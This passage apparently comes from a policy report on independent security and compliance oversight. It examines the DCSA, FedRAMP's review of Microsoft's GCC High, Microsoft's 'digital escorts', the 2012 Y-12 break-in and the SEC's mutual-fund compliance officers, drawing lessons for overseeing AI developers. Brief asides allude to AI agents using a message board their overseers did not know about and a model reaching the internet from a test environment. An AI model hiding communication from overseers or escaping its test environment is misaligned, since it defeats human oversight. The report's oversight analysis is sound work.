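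The inspections that do take place find many problems. In September 2025 there were 1,032 open vulnerabilities, most often in companies' procedures and security training. DCSA also recorded 815 violations that were open at some point in the 2025 fiscal year. A violation occurs when a company fails to follow the rule in a way that could reasonably lead to the loss or compromise of classified information. Companies themselves reported most of the violations, many of which involved classified information on an unclassified system. By the end of that year, companies and DCSA had resolved about 70 per cent of the violations, taking 67 days on average.

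The high share of self-reported violations suggests that many security officers report bad news about their employers. It is weaker evidence that they report all of it, because DCSA has few other ways to learn about violations at sites it rarely visits. The figures also do not measure how many thefts the programme prevents.

DCSA also does not make full use of what it could learn from overseeing so many companies. Its headquarters briefs industry on common failings but produces no annual report on trends, and regional staff told GAO that their computer system makes it hard to find patterns. If a supplier made the same mistake at several companies, DCSA might have all the reports and still not connect them.

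### Officers with little time or experience

Critics complain that many security officers are junior, have other jobs to do and depend on the company for their pay. GAO's focus groups support the first two complaints. In seven of the 12 groups, DCSA staff named the quality and dedication of a company's security staff as an important risk. One participant described an owner who was also the security officer and who said, "I don't have time for this. I'm an engineer". Another said a good programme had collapsed within a year because the security staff had changed.

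Six groups said that poor self-inspections were a sign of other problems. Some participants complained that companies had "pencil whipped" inspections, meaning they had filled in the form without doing the checks. Six groups also thought that many insider threat programmes were ineffective, and at one five-person company the programme consisted of the staff looking at each other.

This evidence comes from 80 inspectors, about a quarter of DCSA's regional workforce, who may remember the worst companies best. GAO did not count how many security officers are junior or hold several posts. But the rule allows the arrangement the inspectors describe, since one employee can be the senior management official, the security officer and the insider threat official. This may be unavoidable at a five-person firm, but at a company the size of an AI developer, the person with the most reason to keep a project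 moving would also decide whether to report its security failures.

GAO gives no figures on security officers' pay, but the rule leaves them dependent on the company because it requires them to be employees and does not protect their salary or budget. They still have some reason to resist pressure, because an officer who hides a loss of classified information may lose their own clearance and, with it, the chance to do similar work elsewhere.

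An officer at an American-owned company also lacks the protection that a foreign-owned company has to provide. The senior management official can usually replace the officer without anyone else's agreement. The company must tell DCSA who the new officer is, but does not have to explain why the old one left.

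## US government systems on commercial clouds

A company with classified contracts picks its own security officer and can usually replace them. By contrast, each of a federal agency's own computer systems needs an authorizing official, who remains responsible for the risk even when a company such as Microsoft owns and maintains the machines. The agency may have no one who can see what the company's engineers do.

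### The four roles

NIST, the US government's standards agency, sets out the procedure in *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), known as SP 800-37. NIST also publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that a draft standard for AI developers borrows from. An unofficial guide from Rolling Thunder Security summarises the main roles.

| Role | Main duty |
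|---|---|
| Authorizing official | Decides whether the system may run, accepts the risk and is personally accountable for the decision |
| System owner | Operates and maintains the system, and presents the evidence to the authorizing official |
| System security officer | Looks after security from day to day, puts controls in place and monitors the system |
| Control assessor | Tests independently whether the controls are in place and working |

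NIST allows only government staff to serve as authorizing officials, because accepting risk for an agency is a government function. Contractors can work as security officers or assessors. According to *800-137*, a set of notes on NIST's framework, the authorizing official cannot also own the system, so nobody approves a system they run themselves.

The system security officer helps operate the system, so the independent check has to come from the assessor. SP 800-53 requires an independent assessor to have no actual or apparent conflict of interest over how the system is built or run. Assessors may not judge their own work, act as managers or employees of the organisation they assess, or become advocates for whoever hires them. The authorizing official decides how much independence is needed based on the risk.

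Under SP 800-53, the authorizing official must also accept any controls that the system inherits from elsewhere (CSF Tools, *CA-6*). On a commercial cloud, the official is therefore accepting the work of people the agency did not hire.

### FedRAMP

The government set up FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, in 2011 so that agencies could share one review of a cloud service instead of each doing its own. The General Services Administration (GSA) runs the program. A FedRAMP certification covers only the cloud service, so an agency's authorizing official must still grant a separate "authorization to operate" for the agency's own system.

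FedRAMP used to call its approval an authorization as well. It changed the name to avoid confusion, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). The firm also says that classes B, C and D replace the old low, moderate and high levels, and that class A is for companies working towards a higher class.

The new name is part of a larger reform called FedRAMP 20x, which replaces much of the paperwork with automated evidence. By September 2025, FedRAMP had cleared its backlog of older applications and cut final reviews to under 30 days (FedRAMP 2025). In June 2026, it issued a single set of rules for all certifications. Rev5, the older type of certification, uses the SP 800-53 controls. In *Time for a Change* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects Rev5 to end by the end of 2028.

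### Microsoft's GCC High, from assessment to monitoring

GCC High is a version of Microsoft's Office 365 for sensitive government data. In March 2026, the news organisation ProPublica reported on how it was approved, using internal FedRAMP records and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

Microsoft first hired an outside firm to assess GCC High. The Justice Department then evaluated it against the same standards. In early 2020 Melinda Rogers, the department's deputy chief information officer, authorised the service, and soon deployed it across the department. FedRAMP's review, which was supposed to be the last step, began that April. By then, other agencies were also free to use the service.

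FedRAMP's reviewers asked Microsoft for diagrams showing where data is encrypted as it moves between servers. Microsoft said this was too difficult, so the reviewers asked for diagrams for its email service alone. After three years, 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, they still did not have what they needed, and FedRAMP ended the review in October 2023. Former reviewers said that Amazon and Google routinely supplied this kind of detail. Microsoft replied that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams and that the company had provided the information in other ways.

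In December 2023 Rogers, by then Justice's chief information officer, took Microsoft's side at a meeting with FedRAMP. She may have been right that FedRAMP was dismissing her department's work too readily. But she was also defending her own decision, and her department would have found it expensive to stop using the service. (Microsoft hired her in 2025, and says the job had no connection with GCC High.)

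FedRAMP restarted the review in 2024 with a new team. The team finished reviewing only two of the many services in GCC High and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP nevertheless approved GCC High on 26 December 2024, with conditions and a warning about unknown risks. Its main reason was that a refusal would affect agencies already using the service. Each new deployment had made it harder for an authorizing official to withdraw permission.

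The next stage is continuous monitoring, in which the provider keeps reporting on the service and agencies keep deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Microsoft says it has met FedRAMP's conditions. Under the rules in FedRAMP's *Collaborative Continuous Monitoring* (2026), each agency decides for itself whether to keep using a service. Agencies should assign staff according to how sensitive their systems are, to read the provider's reports and attend quarterly reviews. These rules take effect for existing certifications on 1 January 2027.

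The system depends on agencies having people who can understand the reports, but ProPublica found that many agencies have too few staff for thorough reviews. FedRAMP can do little to make up for this because it is small. As of March 2026, it had about two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million.

Current and former officials also disagree about whether FedRAMP should judge if cloud services are secure enough. The GSA told ProPublica that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies the information to decide. Eric Mill, a former GSA official who helped write the White House's 2024 policy on FedRAMP, thinks the public expects more. That policy called for an expert programme that could check cloud companies' claims. Mill's version would suit small agencies better, since they are unlikely to get information from Microsoft that FedRAMP's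 reviewers could not get in three years.

### Assessors paid by the company they assess

Cloud companies choose and pay the firms that assess them. A former GSA official compared this to a restaurant hiring its own health inspector. A former Microsoft employee who had worked with Kratos, one of Microsoft's assessors, told ProPublica, "You're paying for the outcome you want." Kratos "vehemently denies" this and points to its accreditation by an independent body. The GSA says the arrangement creates no inherent conflict for auditors who behave professionally.

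FedRAMP's own practice suggests that the conflict is real. It encouraged assessors to tell it confidentially about problems they would not raise with a client or put in an official report. According to a former FedRAMP reviewer, Kratos and another firm, Coalfire, told it confidentially in 2020 that it was "difficult to impossible" to get enough information from Microsoft to assess GCC High properly. Kratos says it would never approve a product it could not fully vet, and does not regard its discussions with FedRAMP as a back channel. FedRAMP also ordered Kratos to draw up a corrective plan because it thought the firm should challenge Microsoft more. Kratos disagreed with the order but gave some assessors extra training.

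FedRAMP (2026) has several safeguards in its rules for recognising assessors, and more in FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026):

- An accreditation body checks each assessor every year and reassesses it fully every two years.
- A firm that has advised a provider on a service must wait two years before assessing that service, unless FedRAMP grants an exception for a pilot.
- Assessors must examine the security measures themselves, including the underlying code where appropriate, and not rely on documents or screenshots.
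- The provider puts the findings in its own certification file, and the assessor must check that it has not changed their meaning.
- FedRAMP can demand a corrective plan or withdraw its recognition, and a firm that loses recognition twice cannot get it back.

These rules should catch careless assessors and some dishonest ones, but the provider still chooses and pays its assessor. An assessor must complete at least two assessments every two years to keep its recognition, so it needs providers to keep hiring it. FedRAMP can assess a service directly only if it has prioritized that service, which it describes as "extremely rare".

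In a more promising change, assessors no longer recommend whether to certify a service when FedRAMP makes the decision itself, according to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*. The provider then has no favourable recommendation to pay for, though it still chooses who gathers the evidence. Assessors still make a recommendation in most cases where an agency sponsors the certification. FedRAMP also expects assessors to explain their concerns during its review, but with the provider present, so an assessor who would only criticise a client in private may say very little.

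A provider can also mislead its assessors. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced the indictment of a former Accenture employee who allegedly hid a cloud platform's faults from its assessors. She has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors did not charge Accenture, which says it reported the matter itself.

### Microsoft's digital escorts

The Defense Department requires people who handle its sensitive data to be US citizens, US nationals or permanent residents. Microsoft maintains its cloud with engineers from around the world, including China. In July 2025 ProPublica revealed how the company had reconciled the two for nearly a decade. It used "digital escorts", people in the United States with security clearances, who supervised the foreign engineers. A typical session went like this:

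1. An engineer in China took on a request for technical support.
2. An escort in the United States met the engineer on a video call.
3. The engineer briefly described the job, such as changing a firewall, and sent the commands for it.
4. The escort pasted the commands into the government's cloud.

Many escorts worked for staffing companies. ProPublica identified two, Insight Global and ASM Research, which belongs to Accenture. One escort said that Insight Global's team of about 50 handled hundreds of requests a month from Microsoft's staff in China. These escorts therefore supervised engineers from the company that paid their employer. A project manager involved in the first contract said Microsoft had also set the escorts' relatively low pay.

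The escorts' difficulty recognizing harmful actions was probably a bigger problem than their lack of independence. According to Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, an escort who suspected malicious activity would end the session and file a report. Many overseers can't stop work immediately like this. But Erickson said that if an engineer sent a harmful script with an innocent name, such as "fix_servers.sh", escorts "would have no idea". A current escort agreed: "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell."

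In January 2025 Insight Global advertised for an escort at a starting rate of $18 an hour. The main requirement was a security clearance, and the advertisement described some technical skills as "nice to have". The company says it tests candidates' abilities and trains them, but a serving escort said no training could cover such a wide range of work.

NIST had recommended years earlier that escorts for on-site maintenance be technically qualified as well as cleared. Doing the same would have been expensive for Microsoft. Erickson said only the people who worked on a cloud service knew how to fix it, so a qualified escort would need much the same knowledge as the engineer. A company with enough of these escorts would have less need for the foreign engineers. Indy Crowley, who promoted the use of escorts at Microsoft, said that hiring US citizens to do the maintenance would have made the cloud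 too expensive for the government.

### What the Defense Department knew

Cloud companies must give the Defense Department a plan for securing its systems. ProPublica obtained the 125-page plan that Microsoft submitted in February 2025. About two-thirds of the way through, Microsoft wrote that a screened operator would escort any "non-screened personnel" who needed access. The plan did not mention that these people included foreigners working abroad, some of them in China, or that the escort might work for a staffing company.

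The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), the department's IT agency, reviewed and accepted the plan. When ProPublica asked about the escorts in July, a DISA spokesperson replied that "literally no one seems to know anything about this". John Sherman, the department's chief information officer under President Biden, didn't know about them either. He partly blamed the department for "not asking the perfect question", and said Microsoft should admit the practice was wrong.

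Microsoft had demonstrated the escort process to Kratos, its assessor, but not directly to federal officials. Kratos did not answer ProPublica's questions about whether its assessors knew that the unscreened staff could be foreign. The Cyber Safety Review Board did not mention escorts in its report on the 2023 Exchange Online intrusion, and two members, including Sherman, could not remember the board discussing them.

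The Defense Department received at least one warning. In 2024 Tom Schiller, a former Insight Global contractor, complained about the escorts to a department hotline and to members of Congress. DISA's inspector general interviewed him under oath, then closed the case in August and referred it to DISA's management because it fell outside the inspector general's remit. A year later, DISA's spokesperson still struggled to find anyone who had heard of the practice. The complaint had probably reached someone with the authority to ask Microsoft about the escorts, but there is no sign that they asked.

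### Microsoft's defence

Microsoft says that it disclosed the escort arrangement and that the government approved it. It says foreign staff had no direct access to customers' data or systems, and escorts received specific training. It had other protections, including automated code reviews and an internal process called Lockbox, in which a US-based employee checked whether a request was safe. Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice-president who helped develop the system, pointed to its audit logs and called the remaining risk "minimal".

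These protections may have helped, because an automated review might catch a harmful change that an escort had missed. ProPublica found no confirmed attack through an escorted session, though it noted that such an attack would be hard to detect. Microsoft declined to explain in detail how Lockbox worked, so outsiders cannot judge how much it helped.

The claim that Microsoft disclosed the arrangement is weaker. Microsoft told DISA that it used escorts, but the 2025 plan did not say that some of the engineers were in China. Microsoft also acknowledges that its written plan for GCC High did not mention foreign engineers, although it says it told Justice Department officials about them before 2020. A Justice Department employee told ProPublica that officials there had learned of the arrangement from ProPublica's reporting.

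### Changes since July 2025

Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Defense Department systems within days of the first report, and later for other government systems. In August Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, announced a letter of concern to Microsoft, an investigation into the China-based engineers and a new outside audit of the escort programme, according to ProPublica. A letter of concern is milder than a "cure notice", which can lead to the end of a contract. The investigation was still open in March 2026.

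The department tightened its rules in September 2025. ProPublica reports that only people from "non-adversarial countries" may now work on its cloud systems, and that escorts must be qualified in the relevant technology. Providers must also keep logs that identify the escort and the engineer, give their countries of origin, and record each command and changed setting. ProPublica also reported that Congress put the ban into law in December for people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and required annual briefings on how well the controls work. GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* describes the ban as covering citizens of those countries, which would include a Chinese citizen working as an engineer in Europe.

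The ban removes the engineers who worried officials most, but the rules on qualifications and logs deal more directly with the problem that escorts could not judge the work. Microsoft also has engineers in India and the European Union, and an unqualified escort would be no better at spotting a harmful command from one of them. The logs let an expert check a session afterwards, but only if someone reads them, and Anthropic had transcripts of its own incidents for months before anyone looked at them.

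FedRAMP's 2026 rules also make the provider responsible for the accuracy and completeness of its certification file, even when an assessor or adviser supplied the information (FedRAMP, 2026). A reviewer could now more easily challenge a vague phrase such as "non-screened personnel" as incomplete, but would still have to notice it.

NIST has not yet filled this gap for AI developers. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a public draft from July, covers the computing environment of AI data centres but leaves operating staff and the supply chain to a separate initiative. For now, a developer like Tarn would have to ask its cloud provider who does maintenance, where they work, who supervises them and whether the supervisor can read the commands.

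## The 2012 break-in at the Y-12 nuclear site

Federal agencies often cannot see what Microsoft's engineers do in the cloud services the agencies rent. The Y-12 National Security Complex is a nuclear weapons plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Federal officials there received a daily list of the site's broken security equipment but still accepted its contractors' reports that security was good. On 28 July 2012, three peace activists cut through the fences and reached a building that stores highly enriched uranium, which can be used in nuclear weapons.

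### Who ran, guarded and oversaw the site

The US government owns Y-12 but pays companies to run it. In 2012 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous part of the Department of Energy (DOE), had separate contracts with two companies. B&W Y-12, a Babcock & Wilcox company, operated the plant and its security equipment, and WSI-Oak Ridge supplied the armed guards. NNSA's local office oversaw both contractors. That year NNSA replaced the local office with a Production Office that also covered Pantex, a weapons plant in Texas. DOE's Office of Health, Safety and Security, which was outside NNSA, carried out independent inspections.

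The main account of the break-in is *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012), which the DOE's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, published a month later.

| Task | Who was responsible | What had gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | B&W ran the system, and WSI's officers responded to it | Frequent false alarms, which made the guards less alert |
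| Cameras | B&W | A fixed camera covering the point of entry had been out of order for about six months |
| Repairs | B&W | The backlog grew while maintenance workers installed new equipment |
| Response | WSI | Officers were slow to investigate and did not follow procedures |
| Checking the contractors | NNSA's local office | Its quarterly reports relied on the contractors' assessments of themselves |

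### The night of the break-in

The activists were Megan Rice, an 82-year-old nun, Michael Walli and Greg Boertje-Obed. They crossed an outer fence that had no sensors, then cut three more around the uranium building. The alarms worked, but WSI did not promptly send anyone to look. (The government has classified the length of the delay.)

An officer inside the building checked the area with a camera that an operator can turn and zoom, although NNSA required fixed cameras for this. One reason for the requirement was that an intruder can watch a moving camera and stay out of its view. The camera showed the activists, but the officer missed them. A second officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. When the activists hammered on the wall, officers assumed the noise came from maintenance workers, who they said often turned up at night without warning.

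The first officer to drive to the scene took a phone call in his vehicle and noticed the activists only when they walked up and surrendered. He did not draw his weapon, and he let them wander around and take things out of their backpacks until a supervisor arrived. By then they had splashed blood on the building and painted messages on it.

### Faults that B&W and NNSA already knew about

B&W had classed its cameras as "security significant", one step below "critical", so their repairs could wait. Pantex classed its cameras as critical. DOE required contractors to start repairing critical equipment within 24 hours, but NNSA's policy set no time limit. After the break-in, B&W repaired the cameras within days. The head of DOE's inspection office told Congress in September 2012 that one of two broken cameras had only needed a switch reset (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *DOE's Nuclear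 Weapons Complex*, 2013).

Another security feature, which the DOE Office of Inspector General did not name, was also broken. It would probably have detected the activists as soon as they entered the fenced zone. Staff had tested such devices only by checking that they sent a signal, so nobody knew how long this one had been broken.

B&W and NNSA allowed "compensatory measures" in place of repairs. If a camera failed, for example, a guard could go and look whenever an alarm sounded nearby. These measures were supposed to be temporary, but a federal official said that cost could make them permanent. Meanwhile, NNSA had told the site to plan for a smaller security budget, partly because it expected new technology to reduce the need for guards, even though the site was relying on guards to make up for broken technology. WSI responded by ending nightly patrols inside the site and reducing others.

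The new alarm system, Argus, made the guards' work harder. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Security Improvements at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2015) found that false and nuisance alarms rose by nearly 25 per cent when B&W introduced it. Argus was more sensitive than the old system, and the project's budget did not cover replacing the old sensors. By October 2011 users had listed almost 200 problems with its maps and labels, 36 of them critical to how the system worked. The project manager put off fixing them until Argus was in use, and security officials were asked not to raise them at daily project meetings.

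WSI also had a long list of concerns about the upgrade and recommended delaying parts of it. A working group from both companies agreed that several of the problems were significant for security. But B&W's project manager treated many of them as "enhancements" to make later, and could not say how many had been addressed by the time of the break-in.

### Why federal staff relied on the contractors' reports

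NNSA's security budget had doubled between 2001 and 2008, and the heads of its weapons laboratories complained that federal oversight was burdensome. From 2009 NNSA and DOE tried to cut costs and interfere less. Some officials called the new approach "hands-off, eyes-on". GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2014) describes three changes that affected Y-12:

- NNSA replaced some of DOE's security rules with its own, which gave contractors more power to accept risks.
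- DOE's inspection office reduced its independent inspections between 2010 and 2012. It also issued fewer formal findings, which would have required a written plan to correct the fault.
- Federal staff at the sites relied more on "contractor assurance systems", which contractors designed and used to monitor themselves.

NNSA had certified B&W's assurance system, but until after the break-in the system did not track false alarms or the maintenance of security equipment, two of the main things that went wrong. NNSA's local office based its quarterly reports on the contractors' self-assessments. NNSA then gave the contractors high ratings based on those reports, so each contractor had a reason to assess itself generously.

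Federal officials at Y-12 knew about the broken equipment. They told the Inspector General that under the new system they could no longer intervene once the contractor had identified a fault and put a compensatory measure in place. One said they had been told not to evaluate "how" the contractors did their work. Both B&W and the federal office received the daily list of faults, but neither worked out whether the faults together left part of the site exposed.

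In March 2012, federal staff did challenge a self-inspection after watching B&W test motion sensors. They concluded that B&W's methods were too weak to protect the classified material. B&W had used its new freedom to exempt itself from the stricter tests. The observers reported that it had exceeded its authority, but they could not declare a breach without the support of other NNSA officials at Y-12, who decided that the problem was not a security vulnerability.

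NNSA awarded the contracts and paid the contractors, so neither company could appoint or remove its overseers. But NNSA let the contractors control much of the information it received about them. This risk had already appeared in 2008, when the contractor at Lawrence Livermore, a weapons laboratory in California, gave itself a passing rating on physical security and NNSA's local staff agreed. When DOE's independent inspectors tested the laboratory, they gave it the lowest possible rating in two areas, including its guards' performance.

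### The leaked security test

After the break-in, DOE's inspection office returned to Y-12 to test the guards, including their knowledge of security procedures. On the night of 29 August, an inspector found a copy of the next day's written test in the patrol car of the WSI official who was escorting him. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials at the Y-12* (2012) traced how it had got there:

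1. The inspection office sent the test to B&W and NNSA's Production Office, and asked them to check it for accuracy.
2. B&W forwarded it to a manager at WSI, the company whose guards would take the test.
3. The manager sent it to two officers. One returned comments, then emailed the questions to the shift captains to help them prepare their guards.
4. Captains and lieutenants passed the test down the ranks, and one lieutenant made copies for the guards.

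Everyone at WSI denied intending to cheat, and several supervisors said they had not noticed that the heading described the document as a test. The Inspector General doubted these explanations but found no direct evidence of cheating. The officer who emailed the captains had warned them that it would not be a good idea for a guard to have the questions "in hand during an audit". WSI later received a copy of his email without that phrase. He said he had drafted the altered version and printed it by mistake, and WSI fired him for being less than truthful.

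The inspectors had sent the test to B&W for review because they needed someone who knew the site. The inspection office said federal officials at many sites lacked the detailed knowledge to review such a test, so it had to ask the contractors. The federal security official at Y-12 also had a copy but did not think it was his role to comment.

An overseer in this position loses some independence even if nobody leaks the test. The contractor's reviewers learn which subjects the inspectors care about. They can also say that a difficult question does not apply to their site, and an inspector who knows the site less well may have to accept this. The contractor then partly decides what is tested. To avoid this, the overseer needs its own staff with the technical knowledge to write the test, or experts who work for neither the contractor nor its guards.

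NNSA blamed the leak on a contractor official who had abused the rules for sharing test material, and disagreed that its oversight system had contributed. Its explanation covers how the guards got the test, but not why a contractor was reviewing a test of its own performance. The Inspector General accepted that contractors sometimes have to help plan exercises, for example to ensure safety, but wanted NNSA to limit their role in knowledge tests.

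The inspectors rewrote the test, began using emails that recipients could not forward, and checked at least one later test in person. These precautions make a leak less likely but do not stop a contractor from influencing the questions. A senior B&W official said he had shared inspection material in the same way at another site, so the problem may have existed elsewhere. The Inspector General had found in 2004 that two Y-12 guards saw computer simulations of four test scenarios in advance, and had received reports of similar conduct at Oak Ridge going back to the mid-1980s.

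### Consequences for the contractors and officials

NNSA suspended nuclear operations at Y-12 for two weeks. It gave B&W 30 days to explain why the company should keep its contract, according to Oak Ridge Today (2012). NNSA also placed WSI under B&W, so one company would be responsible for both the equipment and the guards. When the test leaked, B&W formally ordered WSI to correct the problems that had led to the leak. B&W later took over the guarding itself.

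DOE's deputy secretary told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that B&W's two most senior managers at the site had retired within 12 days of the break-in. Six contractor executives responsible for security and the leaders of the guard force had lost their posts, and NNSA's head of security had moved to other duties while reviews continued. When the subcommittee's chairman asked whether anyone had been fired, the deputy secretary listed retirements and reassignments.

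At least one guard, Kirk Garland, was dismissed in a letter dated 10 August, according to POGO, a group that investigates government misconduct. Garland had 30 years' experience at nuclear weapons sites. POGO considers him a scapegoat and says he was the one who did his job, by apprehending the activists. The Inspector General was much more critical of the first officer on the scene. But even a perfect response by that officer would have come after the activists reached the building, because others had left the cameras broken and ignored the alarms.

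### What changed in NNSA's oversight

NNSA halted further use of its own security rules and began restoring DOE's. Its headquarters security office started regular inspections in 2013, but NNSA dropped them after the agency's new acting head decided that inspections should not be the office's main job. NNSA reorganised the office twice, and by February 2014 its structure was much as it had been before the break-in. GAO reported in May 2014 that federal staff were generally still observing contractors' self-inspections and relying on contractors' assurance systems, with some adjustments.

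GAO criticised NNSA for making these changes without first writing the long-term security plan that an NNSA task force had recommended. NNSA issued a plan in May 2015, nearly three years after the break-in, and followed it with a timetable and a way to monitor progress. GAO then closed its recommendation as implemented.

The old equipment was harder to deal with. The DOE Office of Inspector General examined alarm records from May 2012 to July 2014 and found that more than 35 per cent of the alarms operators handled were still false or nuisance alarms. The site estimated in a review that meeting all its security needs would cost about $300 million, though NNSA said the true cost was unknown.

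### Whether split contracts or weak federal checking caused the failure

DOE's leaders addressed the split between the contracts first, and their case for doing so was reasonable. WSI's guards depended on cameras that only B&W could repair, and often learned that a camera was broken only when they tried to use it. B&W's project manager could postpone WSI's requests, and the guards had to work with the results. The Inspector General agreed that the arrangement led to conflicting priorities and divided accountability.

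Even with the split, NNSA could have had the faults fixed sooner. It had contracts with both companies and could have settled their disagreements. It also received the daily list of faults and could have told B&W to repair the camera at any time in those six months. At the hearing, the Inspector General called the federal reaction "much too passive, much too lethargic". He and GAO's witness rejected the idea that excessive oversight had contributed to the break-in.

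The Nevada National Security Site, a rough comparison, also had a separate guard contractor. Yet a review led by DOE's inspection office found that the problems behind the break-in were not common at other sites with the most dangerous nuclear material, including Nevada. Split contracts alone therefore do not seem to cause this kind of failure.

All of NNSA's sites had also gone through the oversight reforms, but they applied them differently. Officials at some of NNSA's local offices told GAO that they had kept doing their own inspections and had verified what the contractors' systems reported, while Y-12's officials said they had come to depend much more on contractors' self-inspections. This difference fits the view that weak checking was the main cause, though the evidence relies partly on officials' accounts of their own work.

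Combining the contracts probably made it easier to get a camera repaired, but it also meant that the guards' complaints about B&W's equipment went to B&W. When WSI was a separate contractor, it could take such complaints directly to NNSA, although this achieved little in 2011 and 2012 because NNSA's staff did not think they could act on them.

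## Chief compliance officers of mutual funds

Until 2004, compliance staff in the US mutual fund industry reported to managers at the companies they were checking, which was much the same problem Y-12's guards had under the combined contract. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment funds, then required every fund to have one compliance officer who answers to the fund's board.

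A mutual fund pools investors' money to buy shares, bonds or other assets. It has its own board of directors or trustees but usually no employees. An investment adviser chooses what to buy, a principal underwriter sells the fund's shares, an administrator keeps records and prepares reports, and a transfer agent processes investors' purchases and withdrawals. A fund therefore depends on suppliers even more than Tarn does, since Tarn has its own engineers. If a fund's directors suspect a problem at the adviser's trading desk, they have no staff to investigate it.

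### The trading scandals of 2003

In 2003 the SEC and state authorities found that people at fund advisers and other suppliers, including some senior executives, had put their own interests or their employer's ahead of investors'. Two of the abuses exploited how funds set prices.

A fund typically prices its shares once a day, and anyone who orders after that must get the next day's price. In late trading, a favoured investor gets the old price anyway. If a fund sets its price at $10 at four o'clock and news at five makes each share worth $10.20, an investor who can still buy at $10 is almost certain to profit at the other investors' expense. Market timing means moving money in and out of a fund quickly, often because its price is out of date. The price can be out of date when the fund owns shares on a foreign exchange that closed hours before the price was set.

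Compliance staff had noticed some of the market timing. The SEC's *Compliance Programs of Investment Companies and Investment Advisers*, the December 2003 document that introduced the new rules, reports that some advisers let the trading continue because the investors also brought them other business. It adds that the compliance staff may have had no access to the fund's directors, or may have felt unable to approach them after being overruled by their own managers. Unlike these managers, who knew about the trading, OpenAI's incident leaders apparently did not know about the agents' message board.

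Each supplier had its own compliance staff, and fund boards heard from these staff only through the suppliers' managers. Some fund management companies asked to keep this arrangement. The SEC refused because it thought the arrangement had contributed to the scandals.

### What Rule 38a-1 requires

Funds had to comply with the new rule, Rule 38a-1, by 5 October 2004. Several of its clauses protect the officer's independence. The board, including a majority of its independent directors (those without disqualifying ties to the fund or its managers), must approve the officer's appointment, pay and any later change in pay. An adviser that employs the officer therefore cannot punish the officer for a finding by cutting their salary unless the board agrees. Anthropic's policy, by comparison, does not specify who sets the Responsible Scaling Officer's pay.

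Only the board, not the adviser or any other supplier, can remove the officer. It can do so at any time, again with the agreement of a majority of the independent directors. A security officer at an American-owned defence contractor has no such protection.

The officer must give the board a written report at least once a year. It covers how the procedures of the fund and its suppliers have worked, what has changed, what should change, and any "material compliance matter" since the last report. A matter is material if the directors reasonably need to know about it. According to the rule's text in FindLaw's *Compliance procedures and practices of certain investment companies*, it can be a weakness in a supplier's procedures as well as a violation. Under a similar rule, Tarn's officer might have to report that the testing firm's system let people share logins, even if nobody had done so.

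At least once a year, the officer must meet the independent directors without managers or other directors present. This lets the officer report an uncooperative adviser without the adviser hearing it. The SEC also expects the officer to keep the board informed of significant events, so urgent problems need not wait for the next meeting.

The clauses on suppliers apply to advisers, underwriters, administrators and transfer agents. The board must approve each supplier's compliance procedures after finding that they are reasonably designed to prevent violations, and the fund must review them every year. Directors may rely on summaries or, if an unaffiliated supplier serves many funds, on a third party's report on its procedures, much as Tarn relies on reports about its cloud provider.

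A promise in a contract is not enough. Many transfer agents had already agreed to separate late orders from those that arrived on time, but the SEC wrote that funds could not rely on those terms alone. They also had to obtain assurance that the transfer agents were following their procedures. The SEC suggested several ways for an officer to check on a supplier:

- direct access to the supplier's compliance staff
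- regular reports, and special reports when something goes wrong
- audits that the fund arranges itself
- statistical analysis of the supplier's work, which might reveal violations that nobody has reported

Tarn's flow-down to the labelling vendor's subcontractor would not meet this standard unless someone also checked that the subcontractor was complying.

The last protection makes it unlawful to "coerce, manipulate, mislead or fraudulently influence" the compliance officer. The ban applies to the fund's own directors, officers and employees, its adviser, its underwriter and anyone acting under their direction. An adviser's manager who gave the compliance officer a false account of a trade could break the law even if the trade itself was legal. The SEC left administrators and transfer agents off the list, so the ban covers them only when they act under the direction of someone on it.

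The officer's power to stop work is less clear. The SEC expects the officer to be senior enough to make others follow the procedures, but the rule does not expressly let the officer halt trading or suspend a supplier. The rule protects the officer's pay but not the budget for staff. An officer who meets serious resistance will probably have to ask the board to act.

The SEC can act against a fund for inadequate procedures even if no investor has lost money. A regulator with a similar power over AI developers could have acted on the missing checks in Irregular's test environments before any model reached the internet.

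### When the adviser employs the officer

The rule lets the adviser or the administrator employ the officer, and the SEC expected this to be common. It considered requiring the officer to work only for the fund but thought this would make the officer less effective. Since funds have no staff, such an officer would be cut off from the fund's daily operations and would depend on what the adviser's senior managers chose to pass on. An officer inside the adviser can get information directly from the trading desk, and managers are more likely to ask a colleague about a plan before they carry it out.

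The SEC recognised that this creates a conflict of interest. It argued that an officer who hid the adviser's failures would risk losing the post and would be unlikely to get another, because no other board would approve the appointment. This should deter an officer who expects the failures to come to light, but it is less of a deterrent if the officer thinks nobody else will notice. The adviser may also influence things that the directors do not vote on, such as the officer's other duties, team size and any later promotion within the firm.

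The protection also depends on the directors' own independence. In 2004 the SEC tried to require funds that used certain exemptions from the law to have an independent chair and a board with at least 75 per cent independent directors. A federal court struck down both conditions in 2006. According to Deloitte's *SEC Makes Technical Amendments to Investment-Company Governance Standards* (2026), the SEC amended its rules on 4 August 2026 to reflect the ruling. Someone from the adviser can therefore still chair the board that protects the compliance officer, although a majority of the independent directors must separately approve the officer's appointment, pay and removal.

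The SEC's argument for letting a supplier employ the officer is weaker for an AI developer. A fund has to choose between an officer who works for a supplier and one who works for nobody involved in its operations. Tarn could employ the officer itself, outside the teams that train and test its models, and give its board the powers that a fund's board has. The officer would then be close to Tarn's own work, but Tarn would still need contract terms that let the officer get information from its suppliers.

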